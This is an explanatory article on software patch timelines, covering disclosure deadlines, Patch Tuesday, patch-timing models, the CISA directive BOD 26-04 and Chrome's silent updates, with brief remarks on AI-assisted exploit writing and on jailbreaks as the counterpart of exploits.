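# Software patches, the attacks that follow them, and how updating AI safeguards compares

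## How a flaw is fixed and attacked

Almost every large program contains mistakes that its makers discover only after people have started using it. Some of these mistakes are vulnerabilities, meaning they let a person do what the software should prevent, such as reading someone else's files or taking control of the machine. The company or group that maintains the program (the vendor) responds with a patch, a change to the software that removes or blocks the vulnerability. Installing the patch makes a machine safe from that flaw. But attackers can also get the patch, study what it changed to find the flaw, and use the flaw on machines that still have it.

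Developers of AI systems make a similar repair when users find a way to get dangerous help from a chatbot. How closely the two repairs compare depends largely on timing, meaning who learns of a fix first and how long it takes to reach everyone. The timing for ordinary software is easiest to see by following one flaw from start to finish.

### One flaw, with dates

This flaw is invented, but its history is ordinary. In March 2023, a programmer working on a photo viewer writes code that reads an image's size from the file and sets aside memory to match. She forgets to check that the stated size is correct, so a file with a false size makes the program write past the end of that memory, a mistake called a buffer overflow. The viewer ships in May 2023, and nobody notices the flaw for more than two and a half years.

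On 12 January 2026 a security researcher finds the mistake and builds an image file that crashes the viewer every time. Her file is a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the vulnerability without yet giving anyone control. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain access or control, for instance by running the attacker's own program. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot of work, and people who measure attacks count the two separately. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI developer Anthropic's models on flaws in the Firefox browser. A proof of concept only had to crash the old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and not the patched one. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that the engine's protections should have kept out of reach.

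The researcher reports the flaw privately on 14 January. On 2 March the vendor's engineers put a fix into the viewer's source code, which anyone can read, and on 20 March the vendor ships an update that contains it. Those 18 days are the release delay. Machines install the update at different times, and the time from 20 March until a given machine runs it is that machine's install delay. The two delays together make up the patch gap, the time when the fix is public but the machine does not have it.

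| Machine | Starts running the update | Install delay | Patch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home laptop that updates itself | 21 March | 1 day | 19 days |
| Office desktop, where staff test updates first | 24 April | 35 days | 53 days |
| Ticket kiosk that nobody maintains | never | no end | no end |

On 30 March an attacker starts targeting people who use the photo viewer. The laptop is safe by then, but the desktop stays vulnerable for another 25 days. The attacker is using an n-day, a vulnerability that has already been disclosed or patched but can still be exploited on machines without the patch. The WannaCry worm of 2017 also used an n-day, and by Xiao and colleagues' count it struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. If the attacker had found the viewer's flaw independently and struck on 1 February, the flaw would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability attacked before a patch is publicly available.

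Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch or disclosure to the first known attack. People can report quite different figures for the same attack if they start counting from different dates. For the photo viewer, it is 10 days counting from the update and 28 counting from the day the fix appeared in the source code. In the zero-day version, it is minus 47 days counting from the update, because the attack came first. Any of these figures may be too high, since earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

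"Patch gap" also has more than one meaning. At Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, uses it for the time between the release of a fix and the user installing the update. Her colleague Willis (2025) uses "upstream patch gap" for an earlier wait, when a supplier of a component such as a phone's graphics driver has a fix ready but the companies that sell the finished product have not yet built it in. The earlier wait can be long even at a fast-moving vendor. The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied took a median of 19 days to be released.

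### Private reports and public deadlines

The researcher in the example told the vendor first and kept the details to herself, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. When the fix is ready, the vendor normally publishes a short notice about the flaw, called an advisory. Microsoft's advisories give the type of bug, its severity and some questions and answers. An advisory usually carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which combines the year and a serial number, so that people in different organisations can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the scheme as a voluntary, international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. To stop the vendor from putting off a fix, the finder sets a deadline, by convention 90 days, and publishes the details when it passes, whether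 or not a fix exists. The deadline for the photo viewer is 14 April.

Disclosure deadlines vary. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them on to vendors, generally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default. Project Zero, which did most to popularise the 90-day deadline, introduced its *90+30 policy* in 2021 to give users time to install patches. If a vendor shipped a patch within the 90 days, the team waited 30 days after its release before publishing details. The photo viewer's vendor shipped on day 65, so the details would have come out on day 95, 19 April. The office desktop would still have missed that date by five days.

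The case for waiting 90 days rests on assumptions about attackers and other researchers. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, lists four in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*: the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw; anyone else who finds it will take their time; the vendor has a comfortable head start; and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. He thinks AI models have made all four false. When he reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store pay nothing, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case he describes, a researcher agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep a flaw secret for five days, but within hours other people had found and published the same class of flaw.

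Project Zero and Anthropic, both large finders of vulnerabilities, shortened their disclosure deadlines within days of each other in November 2026. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days immediately, and Silvanovich announced that the team will publish 60 days after reports made from 2 February 2027 and 30 days after those made from 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. A 60-day limit would have made the details of the photo viewer flaw public on 15 March, five days before the update shipped. A 30-day limit would have done so on 13 February, before the engineers had a fix in the source code. The new rules are meant to make vendors speed up, and they help users only if that happens.

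Vendors told Project Zero that they were worried about this, so the team is moving in steps. They also feared that staff would rush to fix whatever had the tightest deadline and leave worse flaws waiting, and that some vendors would stop trying if they could not meet the limit. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". They certainly have more to do. The security firm VulnCheck, cited in the same article, counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

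The two policies also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives vendors more time for less severe flaws, while Silvanovich sets one limit for all of them, arguing that severity affects how much harm an attack does but not whether attackers will find the flaw. That seems right about attackers, but it doesn't help a vendor with too few engineers decide which flaw to fix first.

Most of this disagreement depends on how often two people find the same flaw. An early deadline gives attackers information they did not have if rediscovery is rare, but a late one mostly leaves users uninformed if rediscovery is very common. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no rate, and Anand's eleven reports concern a single online store. The increase is believable, especially as Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, but neither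 announcement gives the size of the effect.

### Break-ins after the fix

Deadlines govern when the public learns of a flaw, but they don't get the office desktop patched, and old evidence suggests that much of the trouble comes from patches that haven't been installed. In a 2000 essay excerpted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier described a "window of exposure" that closes only when the patch is both available and installed. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) proposed an early life-cycle model and checked it against records of real break-ins from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of attacks from across the internet.

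Their model gives a vulnerability seven possible states. The first is birth, which they date from the first deployment of the faulty software, followed by discovery and disclosure. Correction, publicity and scripting can then happen in any order. Scripting means that somebody has packaged the attack so that people with little skill can run it. Death comes when the number of machines open to attack becomes insignificant. They expected this to happen partly through patching and partly because owners retire old machines and attackers lose interest.

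The model also classes each machine as hardened if it has every available security correction, vulnerable if it lacks at least one, and compromised once an attacker has succeeded. A machine with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet therefore counts as hardened, and it becomes vulnerable on the day the patch comes out, although nothing on it has changed. This is an odd way to describe the machine's code, but it is a fair description of the owner's position, since from that day the owner has a patch to install and attackers have one to study.

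The study covered the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents in CERT's records for 1996 to 1999, and counted only cases with clear evidence of a successful break-in.

- **phf** was a directory look-up script that came with two common web servers, and a gap in its input checks let visitors run commands on the server. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996 and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. The first attack script appeared in June, break-ins rose sharply in August, and they went on until November 1998.
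- **IMAP** was in fact two buffer overflows in the University of Washington's mail server. The finder of the first published it with a fix on 2 March 1997, and a script followed on 1 May. For the second, the university released a fix on 10 July 1998 and an anonymous poster released a script six days later.
- **BIND** is software that translates internet names into numerical addresses. CERT published its flaw on 8 April 1998 and attackers had automated the attack almost two months later. Break-ins lasted about six months, which the authors put down to closer attention from the people who run such central machines.

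In each case, according to the study, patches were available at least a month before sites reported break-ins, and keeping up with patches could have prevented almost all the recorded intrusions. Break-ins rose sharply after the attacks were scripted, and disclosure was at most a secondary cause. A follow-up paper, *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000), fitted one formula to all three flaws. In it, the running total of incidents grows with the square root of the time since exploitation began, so reports come fastest at the start and then slow down without ever quite stopping.

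Three flaws are a small sample, and choosing those with the most incidents favours flaws that attackers could keep exploiting on unpatched machines. Sites also chose whether to report incidents. The claim of a month's warning is hard to check for the second IMAP flaw, whose script came six days after its fix, because the records mostly don't distinguish it from the first. The paper also acknowledges that prompt patching would mainly have stopped unskilled attackers using other people's tools. Even so, reporting habits can't easily explain two and a half years of break-ins through phf, a flaw with a published fix.

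### The same patch for both sides

In 1996, administrators had months to install the fix before the wave of attacks, and many still didn't. A patch still reaches attackers at the same time as defenders. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch (patch diffing), find the flaw and write one exploit that may work against a great many machines, while defenders have to update every machine they own. Some defenders have good reasons to be slow. An update can break something else, and a hospital or factory may be able to stop its equipment only at fixed times.

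Holding the patch back leaves every machine open to anyone who finds the flaw independently. Releasing it without the details used to delay attacks somewhat, and Project Zero's extra 30 days relied on that delay. Silvanovich now thinks withholding the details gives "a false sense of secrecy", and considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is released.

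AI developers instead train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they may add a refusal classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Refusal training, classifiers and account bans are all safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets the system to give help its safeguards should block, which makes it roughly the counterpart of an exploit. Safeguards can also block a harmless request, which is called a false positive. False positives are likely in security work, because a defender testing a flaw and an attacker using it may ask for much the same thing. Anthropic runs a programme that adjusts its model's safeguards for security professionals who apply. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change a classifier there without users having to install anything.

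## Monthly patch releases and the decision when to install

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, which administrators call Patch Tuesday. Because the date is known in advance, companies can have staff ready to test the fixes, and attackers can be ready to study them. Each company then has to decide whether to install a patch immediately and risk that it is faulty, or wait and risk being attacked first.

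### Why Microsoft chose a fixed day

Before October 2003, Microsoft had no monthly release date, and patches could arrive in any week. In *Patch as Patch Can*, Fisher (2002) described the work this created for administrators in charge of hundreds or thousands of systems. For each new flaw, they had to work out which machines it affected, then download, test and apply the patch while more patches kept arriving. Many fell behind, and in 2003 two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread through machines that had not been patched.

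Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database server through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 24 July 2002. It infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes and got into Microsoft's own network. Owners had had 185 days to install the patch, so a shortage of patches can't explain the outbreak. Blaster followed on 11 August 2003 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 16 July, which gave owners only 26 days. Many of its victims were ordinary home PCs.

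Microsoft announced the monthly schedule that October. Administrators who know the date can plan testing and restarts in advance, and they test one batch instead of several. But a finished fix can wait up to five weeks for release, and every machine stays vulnerable until then. Microsoft can hold fixes back because most of the Windows source code is secret. The vendor of the photo viewer couldn't have done so, because its source code was public.

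### What happens on the day

Microsoft puts the new program files on its update servers and posts an advisory for each flaw. Each advisory includes an exploitability rating, Microsoft's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw: "more likely", "less likely", "unlikely" or, if attacks have already begun, "detected". Administrators use the ratings to decide what to install first. Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* reports that one of Anthropic's models produced proofs of concept for 13 of 14 Windows flaws rated "less likely" or "unlikely", so these ratings may now be too reassuring.

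A normal Windows update is cumulative, so one package contains all of the month's Windows fixes and the earlier ones. An owner therefore can't install the urgent fix and leave out the one that breaks a printer. Bundling also makes the number of flaws a poor guide to the number of updates to install. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts 174 Office flaws in that month's release but only seven Office updates. The one flaw attackers were already using was in Outlook, and its fix came with the Office updates, so a machine that had installed only the Windows update was still vulnerable to it.

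On home machines, Windows normally downloads and installs the update automatically, then needs a restart. Companies usually want to approve updates first. For many years they have done this with Windows Server Update Services, a Microsoft program that downloads each update once and distributes it to the company's machines once staff approve it. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Microsoft has removed the program from the preview of Windows Server 2028 and recommends its newer tools, Intune and Azure Update Manager.

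Restarts are a common reason for delaying patches, particularly on servers that people use all day. A hotpatch avoids the restart by changing the code of programs while they run in memory. Machines still have to restart from time to time, because each series of hotpatches builds on a baseline update that requires it. Mynavi News reports in *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026) that in November 2026 Microsoft offered a hotpatch for Windows 11, while machines running a cloud edition of Windows Server 2022 got a baseline update and had to restart.

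Microsoft issues out-of-band updates for problems that can't wait for the next Patch Tuesday. It released several on 14 September 2026, six days after that month's Patch Tuesday. They dealt with remote desktop services that stopped working and USB audio devices that lost sound, among other faults. Help Net Security's *October 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) notes that some also contained security fixes. Microsoft released another on 13 November, three days after the November Patch Tuesday, for a limited number of company devices that had problems after the security update.

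Administrators call the day after Patch Tuesday Exploit Wednesday, because attackers can start comparing the new files with the old ones as soon as Microsoft publishes them. An attacker with a zero-day also has a reason to use it then, since the next scheduled fix is a month away. Attackers used to be slower than the name implies, and even the Blaster worm appeared 26 days after the patch. But in June 2026, when Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that a worm could use and rated exploitation "less likely", Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told administrators to assume that every researcher was already analyzing the patch.

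### How long to wait for faults to show

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) bases the decision when to install a patch on two risks that change over time. The risk that the patch has an unreported fault falls as other people install it and report problems. The risk of a break-in on an unpatched machine rises as more attackers get ready-made tools. Attackers eventually lose interest, but the paper models only the period when this second risk is rising.

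Write p_fail(t) for the chance that a patch installed on day t will fail, and p_breach(t) for the chance that leaving the machine unpatched until then leads to a break-in. The administrator should install on the first day when

p_fail(t) × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing) ≤ p_breach(t) × (cost of a break-in).

If installing takes almost no time, and a break-in takes C times as long to put right as a bad patch, this shortens to p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t). All the costs are measured in administrators' time.

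A study of how often patches go wrong examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 24 had no patch. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of the 112 patches for the remaining entries, or about 18%. Half of the faults came to light within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days because a few took far longer, including one that took 500. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty. A plot of how quickly vendors had settled the problems showed bends in the curve at about 10 and 30 days, and the study suggested installing patches at one of those two points after release.

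Those two dates are based only on data about faulty patches. There was no good curve for break-ins, because many victims never reported them and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable. The best available evidence was an experiment with honeypots, machines that researchers deliberately leave open to attack, in which an old, unpatched Linux system could be broken into in as little as a few days. Twenty faulty patches are also very few for locating two bends in a curve. According to a footnote in the paper, the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since nobody would install patches early and find the faults.

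An example with invented numbers shows what happens when attacks come sooner. Suppose a company loses 100 hours of staff time to a bad patch and 400 to a break-in. The chance of an unreported fault is 16% on the day of release and halves every eight days, so the expected loss from a bad patch is 16 hours at first, 8 hours on day 8 and 4 hours on day 16. Unpatched machines are safe until attacks start. After that, each day without the patch adds half a percentage point to the chance of a break-in, which is 2 hours of expected loss.

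| | Attacks start on day 20 | Attacks start on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Install day under the paper's rule | Day 22 | Day 7 |
| Expected cost of installing then | 6.4 hours | 18.7 hours |
| Cheapest day to install | Day 20 | Day 2 |
| Expected cost of installing then | 2.8 hours | 13.5 hours |

Under the paper's rule, the install day moves forward by 15 days. The table also shows a weakness in the rule. The paper says total risk is lowest where the two curves cross, but that is only true for curves of particular shapes. The company should instead compare what it loses and gains by waiting one more day. Once attacks have begun, each extra day loses 2 hours and saves at most 1.4, so the company does best to install just before they begin.

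The company can't know when attacks will start. If they may start within hours of the release, waiting for other people to report faults is risky, so the company has to test the patch itself. But if a bad patch would lose the company 1,000 hours instead of 100, as it might where an update could stop a production line, the best day to install is day 22, even if attacks start on day 2. Until then, the company would need to protect the machine some other way, such as by taking it off the internet.

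### Who pays for the schedule

Beattie and colleagues took the vendor's release date as given. In 2008 Huseyin Cavusoglu, Hasan Cavusoglu and Jun Zhang published a model in *Management Science* in which the vendor first decides how often to release patches and a customer then decides how often to install them. Each release has a cost for the vendor, each installation has a cost for the customer, and both lose when attackers use an unpatched flaw. Their combined loss is smallest when the customer installs patches each time the vendor releases them. But each side considers only its own costs, so the two schedules may not match. A customer with expensive testing may do better by skipping some releases.

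In the model, the two schedules can line up if the vendor takes on part of the customer's patching costs. Hotpatching is a partial example of this kind of cost sharing, as Microsoft does extra engineering so that its customers can restart less often. Making the vendor liable for part of the damage doesn't line the schedules up by itself, perhaps because a customer who expects compensation has less reason to hurry. The model has only one vendor and one customer, so it leaves out the harm that one owner's unpatched machine does to everybody else, which mattered a great deal with Slammer.

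Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, takes over more of the customer's work. It uses a staged rollout, sending each update to a growing share of machines so that faults show up before every machine has it. In the default schedule that Microsoft documented after launching the service in 2022, a test group chosen by the company got the update immediately. About 1% of devices followed a day later, 9% on day 6 and the remaining 90% on day 9. The last group then had five days to install the update before the service enforced it, about two weeks after the rollout began. Microsoft said it aimed to have at least 95% of eligible devices up to date within 21 days.

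Day 9 is close to the 10 days that Beattie and colleagues suggested, but with Autopatch the company's own early groups find the faults, on its own mix of software, so it doesn't depend on outsiders. However, most of the company's machines stay vulnerable for more than a week after attackers get the patch, unless its administrators shorten the schedule.

### A thousand fixes a month

Microsoft's monthly patch releases have grown sharply since June 2026, when a release with nearly 200 fixes was the largest up to then. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures of 570 fixes for July, about 620 for August and roughly 972 for September. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports a record 1,413 for October and 1,094 listed in November's release notes. A year earlier, the average was around 100 a month, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly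 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many vulnerabilities.

Counts for the same month vary a little between sources, partly because Microsoft also republishes advisories for other companies' flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) gives a higher total for November and calls it a record, but that total is still below October's.

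The number of updates to install has risen much less than the number of vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's December forecast, the CVEs reported across all vendors are 114% above the total for 2025, while the patches in the catalogue of Ivanti, which sells patching tools, are up 22%. But each package now changes many more things at once, and a company that rejects one because of a single fault goes without hundreds of fixes. Childs has asked how many of the patches AI helped to write or test, and how that has affected their quality. These totals don't show either, but the October 2026 update did stop some people from adding printers. Microsoft fixed that fault 28 days later, in the November release.

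Attackers were already using two of September's flaws when Microsoft fixed them, and one each in October and November. These are a tiny share of the totals, but Childs doesn't think attacks are becoming rarer. He thinks AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding flaws in closed-source software, so attackers have less need for zero-days. Schneier concludes that the time available for patching has shrunk to "immediately". Help Net Security still tells administrators to try patches on less important systems first. A company can follow both pieces of advice if testing takes an afternoon, but not if it takes three weeks.

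Microsoft still releases patches monthly. Its two largest releases came out on the second Tuesday, and on 4 December Help Net Security was expecting another release the following week. Microsoft is also testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the kind of environment they affect, as Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026) explains. Browser makers release updates far more often and mostly install them without asking. If Microsoft did the same for Windows, it would release finished fixes sooner, but companies would have to test patches every week again, as they did in 2002.

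### Deadlines for US federal agencies

Most owners are free to decide when to install patches, but civilian agencies of the US government have to meet deadlines. In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and ordered these agencies to patch them within set times. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty.

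On 10 June 2026 CISA issued new rules, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). A binding operational directive, or BOD, is compulsory for civilian agencies but doesn't cover national security systems. CISA's stated reason for acting is that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and its exploitation. Under the directive, the deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four things:

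- whether people outside the agency can reach the machine over a public network
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control

The CERT Coordination Center, which collected the break-in records from the 1990s, lists all 16 combinations in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*. They fit into a smaller table.

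| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

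"Check" means that the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it was installed. In its guidance, CISA tells staff to save the evidence in the machine's memory before they patch, and to finish a report within 72 hours of the flaw being added to the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

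If the office desktop in the photo viewer example belonged to an agency, its deadline for installing the fix would change once attacks began. Outsiders can't reach the desktop directly, and the attack needs somebody to open an image, so suppose that CISA rates the flaw as not automatable but as giving total control. Until attacks begin, the fix can wait for the next upgrade. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue on 30 March, the day of the first attack, the agency has until 13 April, counting from that day. The desktop in the example got its update on 24 April, 11 days after that deadline.

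In Beattie and colleagues' terms, CISA is estimating the agencies' risk of a break-in for them. Exposure and automation make a break-in more likely, total control makes it more damaging, and a KEV entry means the risk has already begun to rise. Few flaws reach the catalogue. Krebs on Security quotes an Ivanti executive's figures of some 95,000 CVEs so far in 2026 and 217 additions to the catalogue. The directive ignores the usual severity scores, a change that Carpenter (2026) welcomes in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*. The change fits the recent attacks on Microsoft's products, because the company had rated both exploited flaws below "critical", the one in Windows in October and the one in Outlook in November.

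Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. Three days will be hard for a large agency, especially since weekends count, as Carpenter points out. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA had already set a similar deadline in October, giving agencies until the Friday after Patch Tuesday to deal with a Windows flaw that attackers were using.

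The ratings may be a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. The directive says CISA publishes its answers on automation and control for every CVE. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at 45.8%, which would leave agencies to rate more than half of all flaws themselves. His employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings of this kind, so it gains if agencies think CISA's are incomplete. Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch yet.

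## Silent automatic updates in browsers

Most people never decide when to install a browser update. Google Chrome downloads and installs new versions in the background, and the user may not notice. The install delay is therefore much shorter than on office computers where staff test every Windows update first. But a vendor that can update almost every machine within days could break many of them at once, so it needs a way to catch a bad update before everyone has it.

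### How Chrome updates itself

A separate program called the updater keeps Chrome up to date. It runs even when the browser is closed, so it can still deliver a fix if a bad version of Chrome won't open. The timings below come from the updater specification of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome.

1. The updater wakes every hour and contacts Google's server if at least 4.5 hours have passed since the last check, which in practice means about every five hours. It varies the timing slightly at random, so that machines switched on together don't all contact the server together.
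2. It tells the server which version the machine has. If there is a newer one for that machine, the server replies with an address to download it from.
3. It downloads the package and checks the publisher's digital signature, which shows that the package is genuine.
4. It installs the new version in the background while the old one keeps running.
5. It reports to the server whether the installation worked.
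6. Chrome switches to the new version the next time the user starts it.

Downloading a whole browser for every update uses a lot of data. A differential update contains only the differences between the old files and the new ones, and the updater uses them to build the new version from the old files. The server has to identify exactly which files the machine already has, and a version number isn't precise enough, because copies of the same version can vary between types of machine. Chromium's draft of a future update protocol therefore gives each package a fingerprint calculated from its contents. The updater sends the fingerprint back at the next check, and the server selects the matching set of differences.

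Even a small change to a program can move much of the code that follows it and alter memory addresses throughout the file. In 2009 Google introduced Courgette, an update method that accounts for these shifts, and it cut one test update from about 10 megabytes to less than 80 kilobytes. Google has since replaced its older updater. As of June 2026, the new updater's specification still listed differential updates as work to be done.

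Google can also limit how many machines get a new version at first. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) describes an update server that offered machines a new version only with a certain probability, which Google set for each release. Suppose the probability is 5% at each check and a machine checks five times a day. About 23% of machines are then offered the update on the first day and 54% within three days. If the new version starts crashing on the first day, Google can set the probability to zero, and more than three-quarters of machines never receive that version. Company administrators can ask for their machines to be early or late in a rollout.

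Stopping a bad release doesn't help machines that already have it. They need either a newer version without the fault or a rollback to an older version. In Chromium's draft protocol, the updater reports to the server whether the machine will accept a rollback. A rollback brings back any vulnerabilities the newer version fixed, so it is a poor choice if attackers already know about them.

### Waiting for a restart

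Chrome can install a fix on Monday and still be running the vulnerable version on Friday, because it switches to the new version only when the user restarts it. Users with many tabs open have a reason to delay that. In early 2009 Chrome didn't tell users that an update was waiting, and Duebendorfer and Frei thought this was one reason new versions never reached everyone. Chrome now shows a reminder that changes colour as the days pass, and it reopens ordinary tabs after the restart. It doesn't reopen private windows, and a half-finished form may be lost.

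A vendor that counts installations will miss this delay. In Chromium's draft protocol, the updater reports the new version number as soon as the installation succeeds, even if the user is still running the old version.

On some machines, no update is waiting to be applied at the next restart. Internet cafés and test laboratories often reload a saved copy of the system at every startup, which brings back the old browser. Firewalls can block the updater, and some users delete it. Companies can turn off background updates through their own settings, although the updater still updates itself.

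Other people avoid updates on purpose. After an earlier browser study in 2008, Duebendorfer and Frei heard from many users who found updates inconvenient. Some had seen an installation prompt appear during a public presentation, while others disliked a new design or said an update had broken their system. Silent installation removes the prompts but can't do much about an unwelcome redesign.

### Browser versions in Google's server logs

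Duebendorfer worked for Google in Switzerland and Frei for the university ETH Zurich. They used anonymised logs from Google's web servers around the world to measure how quickly people moved to new versions of four browsers. When a browser requests a web page, it sends its name and version number in a line of text called a user-agent string. The researchers counted each browser once a day, using a Google cookie to recognise repeat visits. They then calculated the share of each browser's daily users who had the newest version, and followed each browser's four latest releases for up to 21 days.

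| Browser | How it updated in early 2009 | Highest share on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently, with the switch at the next restart | 97% |
| Firefox | Automatic download, then a prompt to install and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Through Apple's system updates, usually with the user's approval | 53% |
| Opera | Weekly check, then a complete reinstallation by hand | 24% |

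Opera's users typically had to make about ten decisions, such as where to install the browser and whether to accept the licence. Firefox's prompt interrupted people but got them to restart, and Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days after a release. That early lead may matter more now than Chrome's better result after three weeks, because attackers need much less time than they did in 2009.

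Safari is a useful case because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same browser. Version 3.1.1 reached 53% of Safari 3 users after 21 days. Apple then restricted version 3.2.1 to users with recent operating system updates, and it reached only 33%. Users may have differed a little between the two releases, but the new requirement is the most likely reason for most of the drop.

The comparison between browsers is weaker evidence. The paper claims to prove that silent updates work best, but the four browsers also had different users and checked for updates at different intervals. Chrome had been out for only a few months, so many of its users were probably enthusiasts, and few were on company networks that control updates. The table also shows each browser's best result from four releases, not its average.

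Each percentage covers only people on the same major version, so someone still using Firefox 2 didn't count as an outdated Firefox 3 user. The researchers' 2008 study counted more broadly and found that 45.2% of internet users didn't have the latest version of their browser. Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, is missing from the 2009 results because it reported only its major version number. The researchers expected it to fall between Safari and Firefox but had no data to test this.

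Google, Duebendorfer's employer, also had an interest in the result. Its browser ranked first, and the paper encourages other companies to use Google's newly open-sourced updater. The logs were private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the count.

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) used data from outside Google to follow ten common programs, including browsers, on 8.4 million machines over five years. Programs with automatic updates had significantly shorter median times to patch, which supports the main finding of 2009. The 2009 method is now harder to repeat because, since 2022, Chrome has left the detailed version number out of its user-agent string, and websites have to request it separately.

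### From six weeks to two

Faster installation helps only once the vendor has released a fix, and browser makers have also shortened the wait for that release. For more than a decade Google released a main version of Chrome every six weeks, and it later added security updates every two weeks between them. In *Speeding up Chrome's release cycle*, Mineer (2021) announced a change to four weeks between main versions, starting with Chrome 94 in the third quarter of 2021. Google made the security updates weekly in 2023. It began releasing main versions every two weeks with Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026.

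One reason for the latest change is that AI tools and outside bug reports are producing more patches, which shorter cycles make easier to manage, according to Mason and Ravichandran (2026) in *Fresher features, faster fixes*. Google also wants to release fixes sooner because they can appear in Chromium's public source code before users get them. The two managers argue that smaller releases cause less disruption and make it easier to find the cause of a new fault.

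Chrome's new release timetable cuts the longest wait for an ordinary code change from 57 days to 36, according to the dates in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). Some weeks before each release, engineers make a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and stop adding ordinary changes to it. On the old timetable, a change that just missed one branch waited 28 days for the next and another 29 for the release. Google can add urgent security fixes to a version that is already out, so the shorter cycle matters most for fixes that nobody marked as urgent, including any whose importance the engineers missed.

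Google did this without giving up all of its testing time. Since 2023 it has made an early stable release to a small share of users. For Chrome 153 the early release came on 26 August, 13 days before the main release, which is the same gap as under the old timetable.

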